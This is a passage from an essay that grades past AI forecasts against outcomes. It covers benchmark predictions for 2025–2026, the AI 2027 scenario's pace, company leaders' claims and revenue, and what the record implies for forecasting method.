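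A single early success doesn't show that a 10 percent forecast was wrong, since one in ten events given that probability should happen. The forecasts are harder to excuse because AI helped settle two more of these problems by November. But the three successes are closely related, since anyone who had foreseen how good AI would become at proofs would have expected all of them. Almost nobody foresaw this. Todd names Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, as one of the few exceptions. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

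### One year ahead

Forecasts for a single year have been much closer. In a survey at the start of 2025, people predicted the best scores AI would reach on several benchmarks by the end of that year. The first four rows below, mostly from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, show how accurate they were. The last two rows are from LEAP and concern the end of 2026.

| Measure | Median forecast | What happened |
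|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 81% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 14% | 33% about a year early |
| METR's time horizon at 80 percent success | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May |

On SWE-bench, by contrast, progress was slower than forecasters expected, so always predicting more progress would not have worked in every case.

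LEAP's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro was the worst. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert did not expect a score of 33 percent until the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached it soon after the survey closed. Scores from different periods are not quite comparable because the benchmark's questions change over time, but that hardly explains a five-year error.

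The time-horizon forecast failed even faster. When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, the longest horizon at 80 percent success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR published a figure of 3.1 hours on May 8, while the survey was still open.

Todd gives two reasons for his own misses that probably apply to other forecasters too. First, AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last. He often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. Second, he projected benchmark scores in a straight line when he should have projected continued doubling. If a score doubles from 2 to 4 percent in six months, a straight line gives 10 percent eighteen months later, but continued doubling gives 32 percent. Scores have to level off as they approach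 100 percent, so projecting by doubling works only for low scores, which is where most new benchmarks start.

Forecasters were underestimating progress on AI benchmarks before the current boom. Open Philanthropy commissioned a set of AI forecasts from Metaculus in 2019, and Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, scored the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, but that error was small enough that it could have been chance.

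### AI 2027, graded

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is unusually easy to check because it tells a story about the following few years and includes specific figures. In the story, AI takes over coding at the start of 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year.

In Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, two of those authors compared the story with events up to the end of 2025. They calculated a pace for each measure. If something happens in the scenario after ten months and in reality after twenty, the pace is 0.5. Their overall figure was about 65 percent. The details varied a great deal:

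- OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months after the leading company in the scenario did.
- SWE-bench scores had risen only 2.5 points by the middle of 2025, when the scenario had them rising 13.
- Time horizons kept almost exactly to one of the original model's central paths, but grew at only 66 percent of the pace in the graph that the authors had published, which contained an error.

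The authors graded their own work and had to choose how to combine the results. Averaging every individual prediction would have given 75 percent, but they considered that a worse measure and reported the lower figure, which is some reassurance. They also published their spreadsheet.

A pace converts easily into dates. The scenario's takeoff runs from about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65 percent of that speed it would run from

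21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months to 33 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 51 months

after April 2025, which is from late 2027 to the middle of 2029. In July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the pace to about 75 percent, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it between 70 and 90 percent. At 80 percent, takeoff would begin in the summer of 2027 and end about fifteen months later.

This is an impressive record for a scenario that many people dismissed as science fiction in 2025. A forecast of progress at half the scenario's pace would have been less accurate. But the scenario described what its authors considered the single most likely course of events, and their median dates were later. Those medians have moved both later and earlier. In February 2026 Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s, and by November both expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

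The grading covers the part of the story that mostly extends trends, while the part about takeoff has had only one partial test. Lifland and colleagues calculate that the AI-driven speedup implied by METR's report on Anthropic is five months ahead of the scenario. If they are right, reality is behind *AI 2027* on most easily measured things but ahead on the one that matters most for takeoff. That combination is possible, but it should make us suspicious of the speedup estimate, which depends on METR's disputed judgment that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration.

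### Company leaders

Todd's October 2026 comparison, which covered about eighteen months, found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. The heads of AI companies, who are often accused of exaggerating to attract money, were mostly the only group that had been too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd suggests that a reader would have done well to expect whatever company leaders predicted for the next six months to happen in six to eighteen months instead.

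A stricter scorer gets a worse result for them. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions, and by September 2026 it had settled five. The only success was AI winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. Three of the four failures came from company leaders:

- Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to be writing 90 percent of code in 2025.
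- Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce that year.

These two verdicts conflict less than they seem. The ledger counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a failure, just like one that never comes true. It also collects the loudest predictions, which are likely to be the most extreme. Todd asks how far off the leaders were, and a year is a small error compared with the researchers' 28-year error on the Millennium problems. The size of the error is usually more useful for planning, but the ledger is a good reason to be wary of taking a leader's date literally.

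Musk gave the end of 2027 as his date for AI that can do all digital work, which was then about fifteen months away. Todd's rule, which allows up to three times as long, extends the range to the middle of 2030. The rule may not work for longer forecasts or larger claims, and Musk's prediction about AI smarter than any human shows how it could fail.

Company leaders could plausibly forecast well because they see unreleased models and know how much computing power their companies have ordered, so some of what they predict is already under way. They also have a strong reason to sound confident, but in 2025 their information seems to have mattered more than that bias.

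### Money, but not growth

Forecasters underestimated both how much people would pay for AI and how much they would use it at work. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027* predicted too little revenue. It gave the largest AI company $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Most of the panel thought AI would assist with 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7 percent.

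Most forecasters, including Todd, expected AI to have no large effect on measured output or employment by now, and it has had none. Revenue of $100 billion is less than a thousandth of world output, so AI companies can grow very quickly for some time before it shows in the growth figures. People who expect rapid change mostly predicted no large effect yet either, so its absence is little help in telling good forecasters from bad ones.

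The forecasters in the 2022 tournament who underestimated AI were far too optimistic about climate technology. They expected machines to remove between 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. The forecasters underestimated progress in software and overestimated progress in technologies that require physical construction, so a lack of imagination about technology alone doesn't explain their errors. This pattern fits the view that AI will change computer work long before it changes factories and power stations.

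### A method or a temperament

Ranked by how well they have forecast AI since 2022, the groups fall in roughly this order: company leaders, builders of detailed models, AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The order is about the same when they are ranked by how fast they expected AI to improve. When AI improves faster than nearly everyone expected, the people who expected the fastest progress look the most skilled, whatever their reasons. In 1985, twenty years after Simon's prediction, the same comparison would have put the skeptic Dreyfus first.

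To separate skill from enthusiasm, we need questions that the enthusiasts got wrong. There are a few, such as SWE-bench scores in 2025, the pace of progress in *AI 2027* and Musk's prediction for 2025. They suggest that the best forecasts were somewhat below the boldest ones and well above the median. That is useful to know about the past two years, but it doesn't tell us how to make good forecasts.

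There is better evidence for extrapolating trends. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did not beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. The median of many forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not beat the algorithm either. A second algorithm, which assumed that nothing would change, also did better than individuals, because many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. It would have done very badly on AI benchmarks.

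Trend lines have also successfully predicted AI's progress at forecasting. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, recalls that people who extend lines on graphs had long expected AI to overtake the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several systems had probably matched superforecasters on a standard test.

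A bare trend line is neither an inside nor an outside view, but a forecaster needs some understanding of the causes to choose which trend to extend, as Todd found when choosing between the pace before 2024 and the pace since. The record is therefore better for fairly modest forecasts that extend recent measurements of AI on a sensible scale than for either general base rates or intuition. It doesn't support the idea that outsiders should distrust anyone with inside knowledge.

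Superforecasters deserve credit for how quickly they revised their forecasts. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, they raised their estimate of AI's impact by 2040, measured on a ten-point scale of technological importance, about twice as much as the experts did. They now expect an eight-hour time horizon at 80 percent success by 2028, two years before the experts do. Forecasters who start from a low base rate can catch up with those who started closer to the truth if they revise quickly.

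We can't infer much about takeoff from any of this. Flyvbjerg's remedy for biased forecasts is to adjust them by the usual error in similar past forecasts, but here that error depends on which past forecasts we count. Predictions of human-level AI from before 2012 were too early whenever anyone could check them, while predictions of benchmark scores since 2022 have mostly been too late. Both can be true if people underestimate how soon AI will reach each milestone but overestimate how close that milestone brings us to general intelligence. In that case, a correction based on benchmark forecasts would be wrong for forecasts of human-level AI.

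The tournament's organizers had hoped that accuracy on short-term questions would show whose long-term forecasts to trust. They compared participants' accuracy with their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. Someone can be very good at extending a trend for two years without having any special insight into whether research by machines will accelerate. The next group of questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022, superforecasters put the chance of this at 1 percent and domain experts at 9 percent.
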